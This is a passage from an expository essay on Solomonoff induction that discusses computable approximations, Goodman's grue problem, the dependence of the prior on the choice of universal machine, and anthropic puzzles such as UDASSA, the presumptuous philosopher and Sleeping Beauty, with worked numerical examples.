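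I think Sterkenburg is right that we can't use M to certify a practical predictor. But the log-loss bound is useful without M, because it holds for any Bayesian mixture, including one that a laptop can compute. For example, a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted programs has a total log loss at most ten bits higher than that of the best program.

### Predictors that people can run

Context tree weighting, originally a data compression method, is a computable mixture over a large class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis predicts the next bit from the last few bits, up to a fixed depth. The number of hypotheses grows doubly exponentially with the depth, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a single data structure gives the exact weighted average over all of them. The log-loss bound therefore still holds against every hypothesis in the class, but it gives no protection against patterns outside the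 class, such as a bus that is late on prime-numbered days.

Other methods replace the list of programs with a few guesses from a language model. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, already an old model by then, on puzzles in which the solver must work out how one small coloured grid turns into another. GPT-4 proposed 6 or 20 rules per puzzle. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying its brevity by the share of cells it got right, then combined the rules' predictions for each cell of a new grid, weighted by these scores. For comparison, they also weighted the same rules by Bayes' rule with equal priors.

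| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Brevity × accuracy | Bayes, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shifting columns | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| B, moving a shape to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| C, shifting columns | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The grids have 25 cells, so the scores differ by four cells on the first puzzle and by one on the last. Three puzzles are too few to show which weighting is better. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't universal. The log-loss bound also doesn't apply to it, because a share of correct cells is not a likelihood. The bound does apply to the Bayesian comparison. With equal priors on the six rules, its log loss can exceed the best rule's by at most 2.6 bits.

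*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* extends Solomonoff induction to training on a whole dataset. Young puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on a collection of separate sequences, such as documents. The total extra log loss, compared with the machine that generated the collection, is at most −log₂ of that machine's prior weight. If the weight is 2^(−100), the total extra loss over a million documents is at most 100 bits, and the average excess tends to zero as the collection grows. Young also proves that this construction yields exactly the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The construction involves no approximation, so it keeps the full guarantee but is just as incomputable.

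Neural networks can be trained to approximate the mixture itself. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of randomly chosen programs, and Young reports that transformers, the design behind today's language models, predicted it best. In a purely theoretical paper from October 2026, Li and Teng asked what such a network can guarantee. They measure how far the network falls short of the exact mixture by η, its extra log loss in bits on sequences drawn from that mixture.

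Averaged over sources according to their prior weights, the network's extra squared error is at most η · ln 2. With η = 0.01, that is 0.007 over the whole sequence. For one particular source of weight w, however, the bound on the total contains a term proportional to η/w. The table gives the bounds for η = 0.01. (Li and Teng add the squared errors for both possible bits, which doubles the totals compared with Solomonoff's formula.)

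| Prior weight of the source | Exact mixture | Network with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 7 | 22 |
| 2^(−20) | 14 | 11,500 |
| 2^(−30) | 21 | 11.8 million |

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, and a network predicts perfectly except after that string, where it gives even odds on each of the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss because the string is so rare. But on a source that always begins with the string, the network makes all 10,000 bad forecasts. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly on a rare kind of sequence. Li and Teng suggest giving rare but important sources a larger share of the training data, because the penalty then depends on that share instead of the original weight.

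Putnam's argument limits this guarantee. If η stayed finite over an endless sequence, the network's total error would be finite on every computable source, which no program can achieve. So for any real network, η must grow without limit as the sequences get longer, and the bounds apply only up to a length at which η is known to be small. The transformers in the 2024 experiments did get worse on sequences longer than their training sequences, although according to Young, Genewein and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how the networks encoded positions.

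## What decides between hypotheses that agree on the past and differ about the future?

Suppose a bus has been on time every morning for two years. On one hypothesis it will always be on time, and on another it will be late every day from next June. Both hypotheses fit every morning so far, and Bayes' rule shows how little the record can do to separate them. If x is the record, dividing the update for one hypothesis by the update for the other gives

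w_1(x) / w_2(x) = (w_1 / w_2) · (ν_1(x) / ν_2(x))

Both updates rescale the weights by the same total, so it cancels. When both hypotheses gave x the same probability, the last fraction is 1, and the ratio of the posterior weights equals the ratio of the priors, however many mornings x covers.

Both weights can still grow, because the record eliminates other hypotheses. Suppose "always on time" starts with a weight of 2^(−10) and "late from June" with 2^(−40). A long punctual record might raise the first almost to 1. The second would then be at about 2^(−30), or one in a billion, and would stay there until June, when a single bus would rule out one of the two. Their ratio depends only on the probability each gave to what actually happened. If it never snows, two hypotheses can disagree completely about buses in snow without any effect on their ratio.

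So anyone who prefers one of the two hypotheses before June is relying on the prior. The same is true of anyone who has a preference between a simulated and an unsimulated world that yield identical observations. Solomonoff's prior at least lets us work out how strong the preference is and where it comes from.

### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for the next one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among its problems, since the evidence supports both hypotheses equally well. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the hope that Solomonoff's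 prior will favour the green hypothesis because it is simpler.

We can test this by writing 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and fixing the step t at which the colour changes. "Green" becomes "always ones", and "grue" becomes "ones until step t, zeros after". A program for the second hypothesis must contain t. A typical number a little below a million, such as 873,214, has 20 binary digits, and these alone reduce the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. The machine must also be able to tell where t ends, which takes another 11 bits with the self-delimiting code described earlier.

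Some values of t can be specified in far fewer bits. The number 1,048,576 is 2^20, so a program can store the exponent 20 instead, which takes 12 bits in the same code. If the instruction to raise 2 to that power takes 5 more bits, the total is 17 bits.

| Hypothesis | Bits needed for t | Starting weight relative to "always ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Always ones | 0 | 1 |
| Ones until step 2^20, then zeros | 17 | 1 in 131,000 |
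| Ones until step 873,214, then zeros | 31 | 1 in 2 billion |

The table leaves out the few bits that the instruction to switch also takes. These ratios stay fixed until step t. The prior therefore gives a definite answer to Goodman's question, at least on a machine where green is the simple case.

### A change tomorrow, and a change some day

There is a grue-like hypothesis for every t, so after n ones in a row, M gives a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0.

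Hutter shows as follows that the probability is not much larger than this. The first 0 can come at only one step, so the prior probabilities of "the first 0 comes at step n" add up to at most 1 over all n. Any such list of probabilities that a program can approximate from below yields a self-delimiting code for the numbers, in which more probable numbers get shorter codes. The code for n can be shorter than K(n) by at most a constant, so the probability that the first 0 comes at step n can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by at most a constant factor.

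This is why a change is more likely at simple values of n. Hutter compares these peaks in probability to solar eclipses and to the cells of an early embryo, whose number follows the powers of two. He also notes that we rarely know exactly where a sequence began. For example, nobody knows how many times the sun has risen. Averaging over the possible starting points would smooth out the peaks.

The probability that a change will ever come shrinks far more slowly than the probability that it will come tomorrow. Suppose the hypothesis "ones until step 2^(2^100), then zeros" needs 40 bits to name the step. No record that people could collect would reach that step, so the hypothesis will always keep about a trillionth of the weight of "always ones". Still larger numbers also have short descriptions, and Leike and Hutter show that the total weight on an eventual exception to a universal law falls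 more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. M soon gives a high probability to the next raven being black, but its probability that all future ravens will be black approaches one at this much slower rate. The weight that remains on an eventual exception was in the prior from the start.

### When a black raven counts against "all ravens are black"

Evidence that can't separate a law from a rival that breaks it later might still raise the law's probability. The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed a general criterion under which every favourable case supports a law, so an F that is G supports "all Fs are G". But "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so by Nicod's criterion a green apple supports it too, a result known as Hempel's paradox. Leike and Hutter show that Solomonoff induction avoids this paradox because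 it violates Nicod's criterion.

They construct a universal machine that puts nearly all its weight on three hypotheses.

| What the observer will see | Prior | After one black raven |
|---|---|---|
| Only things that are neither black nor ravens | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only black ravens | 1/4 | about 1/2 |
| One black raven, then only non-black ravens | just under 1/4 | about 1/2 |

The law holds under the first two hypotheses, so its probability starts at about 75%. If the first observation is a black raven, that probability drops to about 50%. The raven fits the law, but it eliminates the hypothesis that contributed most to the law's probability. The other two hypotheses predicted the raven, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

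In general, an observation lowers belief in a law when the programs it eliminates supported the law more strongly than the programs that remain. Programs that stop cause the repeated falls in belief described earlier. These falls happen on every computable sequence without non-black ravens, whichever universal machine we use.

The proof requires the programs that stop at step t to outweigh those that print a wrong symbol there. A program that goes wrong at exactly step t must in effect contain t. Leike and Hutter describe a program that stops at a complicated step without containing its number. It starts from a simple number n, and before printing each further symbol it searches for a short description of the current step's number. If that number has no short description, the search never ends and the program prints nothing more. Such a program is only about as long as a description of n,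 so it can have far more weight than the programs that go wrong at t. Observing a symbol at step t rules out the programs that stopped there, and the law loses their support.

Solomonoff's preferred rescaling, the normalised prior, gives no weight to programs that have stopped. As a result, the odds in favour of the law among the programs eliminated at each step stay below some fixed limit. The odds among the surviving programs grow without limit, so from some step onwards every observation raises belief in the law. This holds only for computable sequences. Leike and Hutter also construct an incomputable sequence of non-black non-ravens and occasional black ravens, timed so that belief falls infinitely often even with the normalised prior. Their method doesn't settle what happens with random sources.

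They conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault. An example from the statistician I. J. Good, which Rathmanner and Hutter also use, supports this conclusion. One world contains 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If we start with even odds and a bird picked at random is a black raven, the probability that we are in the first world falls from 50% to about 9%, even though all ravens are black there. This example involves no programs that stop, so normalising would not change it. The repeated falls on computable sequences are less worrying, because they come from hypotheses on which the record ends.

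### Simple on which machine?

The 31 bits that count against grue depend on the machine. Goodman observed that someone brought up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before time t, green after) would describe green emeralds as grue until t and bleen from then on. In that language, the green hypothesis needs a date. Neth applies this to Solomonoff's prior. "Always ones" has the shorter program on a "natural" machine, but "ones, then zeros" has the shorter program on a "gruesome" machine, where a predictor may expect a zero after a long run of ones. The same reversal occurs on a natural machine if we record 1 for grue instead of green.

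Defenders usually begin their reply with the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

The proof is that U can simulate V, so any program for V becomes a program for U when we put the code that simulates V in front of it, and the same works in the other direction. The constant is the length of the longer of the two simulation codes. It does not depend on x, so for long strings it is a negligible part of the total. For example, two priors that differ by a factor of 2^1000 on a million-bit string differ by an average factor of only 1.0007 per bit.

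But the constant can be large compared with the differences that matter here. Hutter counts 100 bits as a reasonable size for such a constant, which is more than enough to reverse a 31-bit preference. Sterkenburg points out that no limit applies if we choose the machines to suit a given string.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of how the choice of machine affects probabilities. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Another machine prints s when its input is 0, and otherwise skips the first bit and behaves like the ordinary one. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

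We can rig a forecast in the same way, by building a machine on which the input 0 prints the earlier record of 1,000 mornings, with 100 late buses in no pattern, followed by late buses forever. An ordinary machine gives the record a probability below 2^(−400), so on the rigged machine the forecast of late buses forever is almost certain. The same method could favour the prediction that your desk is about to turn into an elephant. Hutter says that the universal prior automatically penalises a theory fitted to data that are already known, because the theory has to contain the data. That is right if the machine is chosen beforehand, but here we have built the data into the machine, so the program doesn't have to contain them.

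Requiring the machine to be fixed before anyone looks at the record would stop people from building the record into it, but it would not rule out a gruesome machine, because someone can build one using only a date.

### Looking for a natural machine

Requiring the machine itself to be simple is circular, because measuring its simplicity takes another machine. Müller tried to avoid this circularity by comparing how easily machines imitate one another. In his example, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after a single extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard to imitate.

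To make this exact, Müller imagined feeding a universal machine one random bit. Before it reads the rest of its input, the machine may already behave like a different universal machine. Repeating this gives a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine is, and we could average the machines' priors using the shares as weights.

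Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never return. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set, and Müller showed that there is no unique choice. If we rename the output strings by some computable rule, we get another set that is just as good. He argues that this ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. Goodman's example is an instance of this ambiguity, because swapping 0 and 1 from step t onwards is a computable renaming.

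### Do the differences wash out?

The defenders' main reply is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem their forecasts almost surely merge.

The log-loss bound limits how often a gruesome machine can wrongly predict a change. Suppose the machine can imitate a natural one with a 1,000-bit code, and every observation is a 1. Its total loss can exceed the natural machine's by at most 1,000 bits. Each time it gives 99% to a change that does not come, it loses 6.6 bits, while the natural machine loses very little on such a sequence. So the gruesome machine can ever raise only about 150 false alarms of this strength. The bound does not help someone decide today whether the current alarm is one of them. Neth raises the same short-run objection but grants, for the sake of argument, that long-run convergence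 gives the method some objectivity.

Hutter also replies that, although predictions from short strings can be arbitrary, nobody really starts from a short string. If we put everything science has observed in front of the new data, the string becomes very long, and the forecasts depend less on which reasonable machine we use. This helps when the background knowledge counts against one of the hypotheses. For example, if a theory attributes the coming change in emeralds to a process that should already have altered other minerals, geological records can refute it. But if two hypotheses agree on the whole scientific record until t and differ only afterwards, they assign that record the same probability. The formula at the start of this section applies to the longer string too, so the ratio between them is still the ratio of their priors.

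### Neth's dilemma

Neth grants both the long-run defence and the idea that computable approximations can stand in for the uncomputable prior, but argues that defenders cannot rely on both at once.

A usable approximation must be a computable prior. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. The merging theorem then no longer applies, because it requires each prior to give positive probability to every event that the other does. For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that every bit will be zero. Both are computable, but if only zeros come, the first will always give the next zero a probability of 1/2, and the second will always give it a probability of 1.

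According to a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth cites, the same evidence can even drive two priors towards the greatest possible disagreement about some event. This is called *polarisation*, and a prior gives it positive probability whenever it gives positive probability to something the other prior excludes. The two approximations might come from a natural and a gruesome machine, but they might also come from one machine with two ways of cutting the calculation short, so even agreement on a natural machine would not remove the problem.

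Neth considers two responses. The first is to accept only approximations that agree on what has probability zero. Their forecasts would then merge, but each would still exclude some computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it excluded none. The second, suggested by a referee, is to hold the incomputable prior as one's actual state of belief and use approximations only to report it. Neth agrees that this would work if anyone could hold such a prior, but he doubts that a physical reasoner can, since such a reasoner seems able to represent and act on only computable priors. A defender of the second response would need to explain what makes a person's beliefs match M rather than the approximation they actually calculate with, and it is hard to see what that could be.

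Sterkenburg restates the dilemma and adds that the theory supports all universal machines equally, because they are all reliable in the long run. An argument for preferring one has to come from outside the theory, and it will look much like an argument for a particular inductive assumption.

The dilemma seems sound, though people who share some assumptions can still expect to agree eventually. If two people use the same computable list of hypotheses and give every item on it some positive weight, each gives positive probability to everything the other does, and their forecasts merge. They must agree on the list, which Neth remarks would not trouble a subjective Bayesian, who already regards a prior as an expression of personal assumptions. Two commuters might share a list but give "late from June" different weights. No number of punctual buses before June will change the odds either of them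 gives it against "always on time", but they will agree soon after the first bus in June, whether or not it is late.

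## How does the predictor handle the question of which observer it is?

Two commuters in the same town wait at different stops. After three mornings, one has the observation string 111 and the other has 101. A program that simulates the whole town has both records on its work tape, but it can't predict either commuter's next bit without an instruction specifying whose record to print. A complete description of a world can therefore leave open what a particular observer will see.

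### A world and a place in it

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, fills this gap with a second program. The first program, q, generates a universe. The second, s, is the locator, which extracts one observer's data from that universe. Hutter selects the pair with the smallest total length, ℓ(q) + ℓ(s), among those that reproduce the observations so far.

The predictor has to count both the length of the program that generates a universe and the length of the address that locates the observer's data in it. For example, a very short program can print a "universe" made of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, written in binary one after another (11011100101110…). This universe contains every finite string, including a perfect record of your life. But the address of that record would be about as long as the record itself, so the theory predicts nothing until someone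 supplies the data.

In ordinary physics, specifying the observer's location adds little to the length of the program. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. Picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth from the Sun's eight planets takes 3, and you from seven billion people takes 33. The total is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. A full locator would be longer, because it must also specify which signals in that person's body count as the data.

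Solomonoff induction keeps every pair that fits, not just the shortest. If the machine's input consists of a world program followed by a locator, the weight of world q after the observation string x is proportional to

2^(−ℓ(q)) · Σ_s 2^(−ℓ(s))

where s runs over the locators that extract x from that world. The population of the world doesn't appear in this formula. Other people can affect your calculation in only two ways, apart from any effect on the length of q. If their observations so far match yours exactly, the locators that point to them also print x and add terms to the sum. If their observations differ, they add no terms, but they may make your own locator longer, because it has more people to distinguish you from.

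The effect of people who haven't been born yet also depends on how the locator identifies you. It might use your place in the order of births, which stays the same however many people come later. Or it might pick you from a list of everyone who will ever live, using equally many bits for each person. In that case, every doubling of the list adds a bit to your address and halves its weight. A large future population can therefore lower a hypothesis's weight, but only if the short locators use such a list, which depends on the machine and the prior. The weight can fall in this way without anyone observing future people.

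### What the picture assumes

This picture assumes that the short programs for your observations simulate a world and then extract the data from it. It also assumes that these two steps occupy separate parts of the input, so that we can hold the world fixed and compare only the locators.

In his *Summary of UDASSA*, the computer scientist Hal Finney supports the first assumption. He strongly suspects that two-part programs contribute most of the weight of observers like us, because each part can be small compared with a program with all the details of one observer built in. His argument seems plausible, but it compares only two kinds of program, and nobody has surveyed the countless other ways to compress a string of data.

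The convergence theorems for Solomonoff induction cover only its forecasts, not what a program computes to produce them. So even if we live in an external world, the theorems don't imply that the best programs contain one.

The second assumption looks weaker, because a program can save space by using the same bits twice. Suppose the laws of a vast universe take 5,000 bits to write down. A typical coordinate of that length would need another 5,000, but the instruction "now read those 5,000 bits again as a coordinate" is very short. The place it points to would get an enormous weight regardless of what is there. We also couldn't compare the locators without knowing exactly how the program encodes the laws.

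### Two rules for counting observers

Philosophers usually approach the question through assumptions about observers rather than through programs. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Nick Bostrom developed, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, such as all humans. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you favour worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain.

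Suppose two worlds are equally likely at the start. World X has 10 observers in your reference class, 2 of whom have exactly your evidence. World Y has 1,000, of whom 20 do. Under SSA, a random observer has your evidence with probability 1/5 in X and 1/50 in Y, so X is ten times as likely as Y. Under SIA, each world is weighted by the number of observers with your evidence, 2 in X and 20 in Y, so Y is ten times as likely as X.

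Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* shows that the size of the reference class cancels out when SIA and SSA are combined. Bostrom's original version of SIA multiplies a world's probability by R, the number of its observers in the reference class. SSA then multiplies it by r/R, where r is the number of those observers in your situation, so the combined factor is r. Tomasik welcomes this because he doubts that there is a sharp natural line between observers and everything else.

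Others doubt that there is a right rule. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality never requires you to assign particular probabilities to the answers to purely self-locating questions, not even equal ones. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) argues that if several exact copies of you exist, you are the pattern they share, and it makes no sense to ask which copy you really are. He says you can still ask what you should expect to observe next.

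Solomonoff induction is close to Müller's view in one respect. The way the weight is divided among the copies affects the forecast only when the copies will not all see the same next bit.

### UDASSA

In the late 1990s, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed using the universal prior to decide which observer you are. The proposal is called UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to Issa Rice's wiki entry *UDASSA*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano appears to have reinvented the idea in 2011.

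In Finney's summary, the universal distribution is the universal prior applied to patterns of information. It assigns each pattern a probability, called the pattern's *measure*. One kind of pattern is an *observer-moment*, a slice of someone's experience too brief for any perceptible change. Under the self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. Finney combines this assumption with the universal distribution and concludes that you are more likely to be a pattern with high measure.

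The more usual approach is to use simplicity to choose a universe, then apply another rule, such as an equal split, to the observers in it. Christiano's alternative, quoted in Rice's entry, is to "apply a complexity prior to our experiences directly."

UDASSA also differs from ordinary Solomonoff induction because its string is a snapshot of a mind, not a growing record. It can therefore be applied to people who forget, but it doesn't connect one snapshot to another. Suppose someone copies you and then copies the copy, so that three people exist. Beforehand, your probability of remaining the original could be 1/2, because only the first copying involves the original, or 1/3, because three people exist at the end. UDASSA can assign weights to the three final moments, but it has no rule for which of them continues the moment before the copying.

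Another difficulty is that the number 3 is also a pattern, and because it is very simple, it has a high measure. Finney answers by considering only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. This makes sense, but it brings back something very like a reference class.

Dai had already abandoned UDASSA by the time Christiano rediscovered it. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) raised the problem of choosing a universal machine and said we don't know what a justification for the choice would look like. He also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics, and that we shouldn't give uncomputable structures zero weight, since they might exist. He worried that someone would program UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept an uncomputable phenomenon, no matter what it observed. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but then he had to choose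 a set theory, and he could still think of things it left out.

Dai's other objection came from a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You must then guess whether it shows 0, and he will support your family if you are right. All the copies think alike and give the same answer. If each copy counts equally, the probability of 0 is 0.91, because 91 of the 100 possible versions of you are in the case where the die shows 0. But "not 0" is the better answer, because it helps your family in nine cases out of ten.

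Dai concluded that what matters in a decision is the weight of the outcomes you can affect, not the weight of your own moment, and he thought those weights could simply express how much you care about each outcome. But the example doesn't show that 0.91 is the wrong probability. The scientist pays once per roll, not once per copy, so a sensible person could accept 0.91 and still answer "not 0". It is also unclear whether the universal distribution gives 0.91, because that depends on how many bits it takes to point to each copy.

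### One copy or a trillion

Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* thought experiment shows how much can depend on those bits. Physicists have narrowed the possible laws of nature to two theories, T1 and T2, which are equally simple and fit the data equally well. In the version relevant here, the universe contains one copy of you if T1 is true and a trillion if T2 is true. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary. She says T2 is already a trillion times more likely because it has a trillion times as many copies of you.

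A calculation from a discussion on the forum LessWrong estimates how a Solomonoff predictor would weigh the two theories by numbering the copies. Writing the number n takes about log₂ n bits, so the nth copy gets a weight of about 1/n. T1 has only one copy, with a weight of 1. T2 has a trillion copies, and their weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … down to one trillionth, add up to about 28. T2 is therefore favoured by about 28 to one, far less than the philosopher claims.

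This answer changes strangely when we multiply both populations by the same number. With ten copies in T1 and ten trillion in T2, the ratio falls to about 10. With a trillion in T1 and a trillion trillion in T2, it falls to 2, although T2 still has a trillion times as many copies.

People who replied to the calculation found a mistake in it. The locators have to be self-delimiting, so their weights within one world can't add up to more than 1, however many copies it contains. With the self-delimiting code described earlier, the locator for copy 1 is 4 bits long and has a weight of 1/16, while the weights for an endless list of copies add up to 1/8. Even infinitely many copies would therefore give the theory only twice the weight that copy 1 alone does.

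Others argued that the advantage disappears altogether. T1 needs no address, because there is only one of you. T2 needs an address of about 40 bits to specify one of a trillion copies, so each copy gets about a trillionth of the weight. Together, the copies have the same weight as the single copy in T1.

| Assumption about the locators | Weight of T2 relative to T1 |
|---|---|
| Every copy in either world costs the same number of bits | 1 trillion |
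| Copy n costs log₂ n bits, with no way to mark the end of the number | 28 |
| Copy n costs as many bits as its self-delimiting code | 1.95 |
| All addresses within a world are equally long, and just long enough for its number of copies | 1 |

We can discard the second row because it breaks the rules of the machine. The other three are possible. The first row describes a locator that gives coordinates in space and time, in two universes of the same size. Pointing to a spot takes the same number of bits whether or not other copies of you exist elsewhere, so each extra copy adds a full share of weight, as SIA implies. But if T2's universe is also a trillion times larger, every coordinate needs about 40 more bits and the advantage vanishes. With this kind of locator, the weight depends on how densely the copies fill space.

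The limit on the total weight doesn't rule out the philosopher's answer either. T2 can gain at most a factor of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the shortest locator in T1. The limit was very low for copy 1 because its code was only 4 bits long. If the shortest locator in T1 takes 111 bits, as in Hutter's rough count, the limit is about 10^33, and an advantage of a trillion to one is well below it. There is a limit to how strongly a Solomonoff predictor can favor a world because of its copies, but the predictor could still be very presumptuous.

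### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes a smaller puzzle of the same kind. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

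Elga's answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. The rival answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once. SIA gives 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if her reference class contains only her own wakings.

The debate continues. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, treats the puzzle as a question of how to make up for lost information, since if the coin lands tails, Beauty can't keep what she learned on Monday. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, sets up a standard probability space to compare the competing approaches precisely.

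An ideal predictor never forgets, so Beauty's situation can't arise for it in the ordinary way. To apply the universal prior, we have to treat the three wakings as places where a locator could read the same data. The probability of heads then depends on the lengths of the codes that locate the wakings. In Rice's example, the heads waking has code 1 and the two tails wakings have codes 00 and 01. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2. If all three codes are equally long, it is 1/3. Rice doesn't know which of these UDASSA implies.

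The LessWrong post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* assumes that each act of copying adds a bit to the address, which gives 1/2. It then describes a copying game in which a reasoner of this kind loses chocolate. Another post, *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty*, argues for 1/3. It agrees that "tails and Monday" needs two bits, one for the coin and one for the day, but "Tuesday" needs only one, because Beauty is woken on Tuesday only after tails. The Monday waking after tails also has two descriptions, "tails and Monday" and "Monday and tails", which together make up for their extra length. All three wakings therefore have equal weight.

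This argument leaves out two descriptions. A program that specifies the day first needs "Monday and heads" to locate the heads waking, and one that specifies the coin first needs "tails and Tuesday" to locate the Tuesday waking. Suppose the first bit of the address encodes whether the coin or the day comes first.

| Waking | Coin first | Day first | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
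| Tails, Monday | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The probability of heads is now 3/8, which is neither side's answer. The post conjectures, without proof, that the many ways of describing each observer will also add up to the SIA answer in the presumptuous philosopher case.

A reply under *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* shows that even distant, irrelevant objects can affect the answer. If you are the only person in a universe full of paperclips, a search for places with more hydrogen than iron will find you. If a coin toss decided whether you were duplicated, the search would return two results in the case where you were, and each would need an extra bit to tell it from the other. The probability that you have been duplicated is therefore 1/2. In a universe full of interesting things, the shortest way to find you might be a coordinate.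 A duplicate would then be a second place to point to, without an extra bit, and the same coin toss would give a probability of 2/3 that you have been duplicated.

So the rule alone supports neither 1/2 nor 1/3. The choice of machine determines whether the shortest locators are coordinates. If they are, that favours 1/3, because two wakings in the same bed a day apart probably have coordinates of nearly the same length.

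### Infinite worlds and favoured rooms

The best argument for weighting observers by their locators comes from infinite worlds. If one theory says there are a million copies of you and another says there are infinitely many, SIA makes you certain of the second. It then asks you to divide your belief equally among infinitely many copies, which no ordinary probabilities can do. Locators avoid both problems. Suppose the copies live in numbered rooms and the shortest locator gives the room number in our self-delimiting code. The infinite world then gets only about 6% more weight than the world with a million rooms, because the rooms beyond the millionth have such long addresses. (Some supporters hope that long addresses will also take care of Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance out of random matter.)

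But the same code gives some people more weight than others for no apparent reason. The address of room 1 takes 4 bits and that of room 2 takes 7. If there are only two rooms, with an identical person in each, both people should be 8/9 confident of being in room 1. If each is offered a bet that wins £1 in room 1 and loses £5 in room 2, both will accept, since each expects to gain 33p, but the pair will lose £4 between them each time. Both people are equally real, and it is hard to see why the length of a room's address should make either of them more confident of being in room 1.

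The true shortest locator is unlikely to involve door numbers, but whatever it uses will probably give some observers more weight than others. Tomasik suggests that you would be more likely to be George Washington than the fourth child of an obscure enslaved family of the same period, because Washington is easier to pick out. He reports the reply that "president" is too complicated a concept for a short program, which would use simpler physical features. But then person number 1,000,000,000 might have more weight than person number 1,842,017,023 because the number is round. Rice's entry notes that your weight could change as you walk around, depending on your distance from some natural starting point for coordinates, though you would feel no different.

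In an infinite world, observers cannot all have equal weight. A single extra bit in a person's address halves their weight, so the differences can matter even without an enormous number of copies. Weakening the penalty for long addresses brings us closer to SIA, which favors T2 by a trillion to one.

These unequal weights do limited harm to the predictions of people who eventually find out where they are. With a million rooms, our code gives room 1,000,000 a probability of about 2^(−28), compared with about 2^(−20) if we treat all the rooms equally. When the occupant of that room reads the number on the door, the unequal weights add about eight bits of log loss, once. Someone who never sees the number has no chance to correct the weights.

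Dai suggests that the weights measure how much you care about each observer. This would avoid the odd claim that room numbers affect who you are likely to be, but it would also mean caring eight times as much about the person in room 1 as about an identical person in room 2. Tomasik finds this kind of moral weighting repugnant because he thinks the same mind should count equally however hard it is to locate.

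UDASSA is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows which locators are shortest. If ten identical people sit in a row, SSA and SIA both give each person a probability of 1/10. But suppose one is nearest the door, another is under the only lamp, and a third is at the exact centre of the building. UDASSA gives no usable answer until we know whether doors, lamps or centres are easiest to describe to the chosen machine.

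We could give each of the ten people an equal probability, since we have no reason to favour any of them. That is sensible, but the equal split comes from ordinary indifference, not from the universal prior. It also doesn't help us choose between T1 and T2, because we would still have to guess how the length of a locator changes from one world to the other. A rough Bayesian estimate for the morning bus follows the same steps as the exact calculation, but with locators we don't know enough to take the first step. Guesses about T2's advantage range from none to a trillion to one.

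## Do the observers of the future bear on what we should believe now?

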